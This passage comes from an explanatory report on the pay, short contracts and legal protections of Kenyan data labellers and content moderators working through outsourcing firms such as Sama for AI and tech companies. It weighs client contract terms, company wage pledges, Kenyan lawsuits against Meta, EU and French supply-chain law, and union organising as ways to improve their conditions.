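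It shows that for young people with few alternatives, a good chance of a job at Sama was much better than no such chance. Critics who describe these jobs as worthless have to explain that result. Atkin and colleagues put average pay and benefits at 301 dollars a month, about 2.5 times the legal minimum. Because this total includes benefits, it can't be compared directly with a basic salary.

The trial provides much less evidence on job security, because Atkin and colleagues report no results on contract length, renewals or time spent waiting for work. Entry-level staff stayed for 25 months on average, but that could mean 25 one-month contracts or a single long one. Half of the referral group had worked at Sama at some point, and 37% worked there at the last survey. About a quarter of those hired had therefore left, and the results don't show how many of them wanted to.

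The trial also did not compare long contracts with short ones. A firm can cite it to show that its jobs raised incomes, but not that the jobs had to be insecure. The work involved tasks such as tagging and annotating images, so the results may not apply to moderators of violent posts.

### What clients can put in their contracts

If clients control the volume of work, their purchasing terms can reduce the insecurity that follows from it.

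| Term | Version that leaves the risk with workers | Version that protects them | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Fixed rate per item | Rate that covers a living wage and rises with the legal minimum | Invoices and payroll |
| Volume | The client may order nothing | Minimum monthly order, or payment for idle staff | Orders and queue logs |
| Termination | Short notice | Several months' notice and a share of severance | Client contract, final payslips |
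| Pay | "Fair compensation" | An amount per hour for all required time | Payslips and attendance records |
| Audit | Supplier fills in a questionnaire | Random payroll sample and private interviews | Full audit report |

The price clause matters most when costs change. Kenya raised its minimum wages by 12% in May 2026. A supplier whose contract fixes its price for two years would have to absorb the increase or recover it from workers through higher targets and unpaid time.

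Longer notice need not be expensive for a large client. Sama made 1,108 people redundant in April 2026. Paying that many people Sama's minimum salary for three months would cost about 102 million shillings, or 790,000 dollars, before payroll costs and overheads, and the client would receive three months of work in return.

Audits are easier when the client runs the software, as Grace said Meta did, because the client can compare activity in its own logs with the hours on the supplier's payroll.

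The main weakness is that workers don't sign the contract between the client and the supplier. They usually can't sue over a broken promise in it, so a wage clause protects them only if the client chooses to act. The client's most obvious penalty, ending the order, would put the workers out of work. A better clause would let the client withhold part of the supplier's fee until the supplier pays the missing wages, or let the client pay the workers directly. It could also give workers the right to enforce the wage floor themselves, if the governing law allows this.

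Fairwork now certifies clients as well as assessing suppliers. A company gets the first of two labels during an initial assessment of its supply chain, and the second only after follow-up audits one to two years later confirm sustained improvements. A worker on three-month contracts would need four to eight contracts in a row to still be there for those audits.

### What AI companies say they require

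Anthropic has given the clearest figure, telling AFP that it requires pay of at least 16 dollars an hour for data labellers, according to Rojas in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*. At 195 hours a month, that would be 3,120 dollars, about 13 times Sama's minimum salary. It is unclear from the statement whether the minimum applies in every country, whether it covers waiting and training, and whether it refers to what the worker receives or what the supplier charges.

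Outsiders have little information to check it against. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI developers on what they disclose, gave Anthropic no point for its data labour practices. To earn the point, a developer must disclose workers' pay, their protections, and the main countries where they are based, for its five largest sources of human-made data. Anthropic disclosed protections but not pay. The score measures disclosure, so it doesn't show that anyone earned less than 16 dollars.

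Anthropic's supplier agreement requires crowd-work contractors to meet its minimum wellbeing standards, but only to "consider implementing best practices". In July 2026, Anthropic also said that suppliers must follow a code covering labour and human rights, and apply equivalent standards to their own suppliers. Its public summary of the code does not include a wage floor.

OpenAI told Rojas that it has strict rules for subcontractors on safety, fair pay and workers' rights, and that it acts when subcontractors break those rules. Google said it has a code of conduct for suppliers and audits them regularly. Google also sets minimum wellness standards for suppliers whose staff review graphic, violent or sexual material.

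A dispute at GlobalLogic, a Google supplier, shows the limits of such rules. In September 2025, the company dismissed almost 250 people who helped train Google's Gemini models, after several had complained about pay and called for better conditions. Google said that GlobalLogic, as the employer, was responsible for the workers' employment conditions. The timing doesn't prove retaliation, but an audit programme gives the public little assurance if outsiders can't see whether the auditors examined the dismissals.

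Public pressure on a client can win better pay for its contractors' staff. *Google Contractors Get a Raise* reports that the Alphabet Workers Union won two pay rises by pressing Google to extend its own wage standard to these workers.

A wage floor is also hard to verify when workers are paid by the task. Appen said its minimum base rate in Kenya was two dollars an hour, compared with a legal minimum of 73 cents. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenyan data labellers make modern slavery allegations against AI company Appen*, the company could not explain how it guaranteed an hourly rate for work it paid by the task. To guarantee one, Appen would have to record all the time a worker spent, including time on rejected tasks, and top up the pay when it fell short.

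Stanford University (2025) reported that disclosure across the industry had worsened, with AI companies averaging 40 out of 100 on the same transparency index, a marked fall from the year before, though that average covers many subjects besides labour. An investigator can still ask any AI company which countries its wage floor covers, what the lowest-paid worker received per hour last month, and who checked that figure.

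### The Kenyan cases and the liability bill

Courts can compel a company that ignores a rating or a code. Motaung sued Sama and Meta in 2022 over working conditions and his dismissal, and a larger group of moderators sued in 2023 over the redundancies and alleged blacklisting. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts had no authority over it and allowed both cases against it to continue.

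The ruling lets workers pursue claims against Meta, the client, but it doesn't decide whether Meta employed them or owes them anything. Those questions depend on evidence of who controlled the work, such as instructions, targets, software and hiring decisions.

Sama's closure makes the question more urgent, because the moderators may recover little if they win only against a firm that has sold its assets. A judgment against Meta would be worth much more, so former staff should preserve any evidence of how Meta directed their work.

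Kenya's Parliament could narrow this route. In late 2025 it was considering the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024, which Fairwork says could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human-rights violations. Thirty-five workers linked to the Africa Tech Workers movement challenged the bill in court. Before relying on older rulings, a lawyer should check the bill's current status and whether it protects the outsourcing firm, the client or both, because protection for the client would most weaken cases like the one against Meta.

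The government has a reason to favour the industry, because President Ruto has promised a million jobs in digital services and named Sama and Teleperformance among the firms that would help create them. Kings Korodi of Techworker Community Africa, an advocacy group in Nairobi, told Arends that the state is slow to protect workers because it wants to attract outsourcing investment. But the government can pursue these jobs and still make longer contracts a condition of its support.

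### European and international rules

In 2024 the EU adopted a directive that requires large companies to find and address human-rights abuses in their supply chains. EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 to narrow and delay it. Under that agreement, the directive covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. These companies don't have to comply until July 2029. The agreement also removed the EU-wide rules on civil liability, so a worker's right to damages would depend on national law.

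France has had a similar law since 2017. It requires the largest French companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious abuses at their subsidiaries and regular suppliers. If a company fails to do so, people with a legitimate interest can send it a formal notice and, after three months, ask a French court to order compliance. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, so this may be the most useful European law for its staff in Nairobi. They would probably need help from a French union or campaign group to use it.

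EU rules on platform work offer less. Leïla Chaibi, a member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Platform Work Directive, told Rojas that neither the directive nor the EU's AI law mentions click workers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Its general rules can cover online tasks, but only when people do the work inside the EU, so someone who trains a chatbot from Nairobi would not benefit.

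In June 2025, members of the International Labour Organization chose to draft a binding convention on platform work and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. The convention would bind only countries that ratify it. It is aimed at people who find or receive work through digital platforms, so it may not cover employees in delivery centres. Anyone citing it needs to check the final definition of a platform and whether Kenya has ratified it. Kenya's Employment Act will remain more useful for most outsourcing employees.

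### Unions and other worker organisations

Workers who had moderated content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi in May 2023 to form the African Content Moderators Union. Under Kenyan law, a new union must also apply to the Registrar of Trade Unions, who can refuse to register it if an existing union already represents much of the same workforce. Vague job titles add to this risk, because a moderator whose contract calls her a customer service representative may appear to belong to a different sector.

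Registration doesn't oblige an employer to negotiate either. The employer must recognise a union for bargaining only if the union represents a simple majority of the employees eligible to join. Suppose a centre has 1,000 eligible staff and 501 of them are union members. If a fifth of the staff leave within three months, and members leave at the same rate as everyone else, the union loses about 100 members and has to recruit half of the 200 replacements to keep its majority. A firm can make the union lose its majority faster by not renewing the contracts of known members.

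Former moderators can still campaign, gather evidence and support court cases, as members of this union have done. But they don't count towards a majority at a firm that no longer employs them. An investigator should therefore ask for the union's registration certificate and its current membership at each employer before assuming it can bargain.

The Data Labelers Association has drafted a code of conduct for employers. It calls for an employment contract with fair pay, breaks, freedom of association and psychological support for people who see harmful material. The association developed the code with Kenya's labour and information technology ministries and others, according to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. The association's vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, said the outsourcing firm CloudFactory was already willing to offer longer contracts,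 better pay and travel expenses. The association also wants an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements, 404 Media reports.

A code can bring results sooner than a new law, but a company can ignore it. It would be harder to ignore if employers wrote its terms into employment contracts, which workers can enforce, or if clients required suppliers to follow it. CloudFactory's willingness is a promise, as Sama's was in 2023, and both can be checked against the dates on workers' next contracts.

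*Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) describes Data Workers United, a newer attempt to connect workers across borders. More than a hundred people joined its online launch in late November 2026. Workers from countries including Kenya, Brazil and Germany run it with the DAIR Institute, a research group, and Superrr, a Berlin non-profit. Over two years, they plan to offer training, help with labour disputes and build a network, and they may hold a global congress in autumn 2027.

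The initiative can't bargain with an employer, and its money comes from a philanthropic fund linked to the founder of eBay, not from members' fees. But it can help with a problem that national unions can't solve alone. A client may move work to another country after a dispute, and workers in touch with colleagues there will notice sooner.

Its organisers cite the works councils at TikTok, Majorel and Telus in Germany as examples. German law gives a works council a say in shift times, temporary overtime and monitoring software, and the council doesn't first have to prove that most staff are union members. Kenyan employees of the same multinational have no equivalent, so the German model depends on law as much as on organising.

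### Which route can compel whom

| Route | Who can compel whom | Speed | Effect of a short contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwork rating | Nobody; it relies on reputation | Some changes within months; two years between Sama's scores | Workers may leave before anyone checks the promises |
| Client's purchasing terms | The client can compel the supplier | Days or weeks, if it wants to act | Ending the order may end the job |
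| Kenyan labour court | A worker can compel the employer, and possibly the client | Years in the Meta cases | The job ends long before the ruling |
| Collective bargaining | A recognised union can compel the employer to negotiate | Depends on registration and membership | Turnover can destroy the majority |
| French vigilance law | A French court can compel the parent company | At least three months before a claim | Workers need an organisation that outlasts their jobs |
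| EU supply-chain directive | National authorities can compel large companies | From July 2029 | Many affected workers will have left |
| Code of conduct | Nobody, unless a contract includes it | As soon as an employer agrees | The firm can drop it at renewal |

When a worker's contract ends next month, usually only the client can act in time. A union or campaign group can complain to the client without revealing her name, and can ask for an extension while the client investigates. Court is better suited to recovering money after the job ends, when the employer can no longer punish her by refusing to renew her contract.

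A worker on short contracts may lose part of her claim if she waits too long to bring it. Kenya's Employment Act generally allows three years, and an employer may argue that this period runs separately for each contract. A claim for unpaid overtime from the first of a long series of contracts could then be out of time even though she still works for the same firm.
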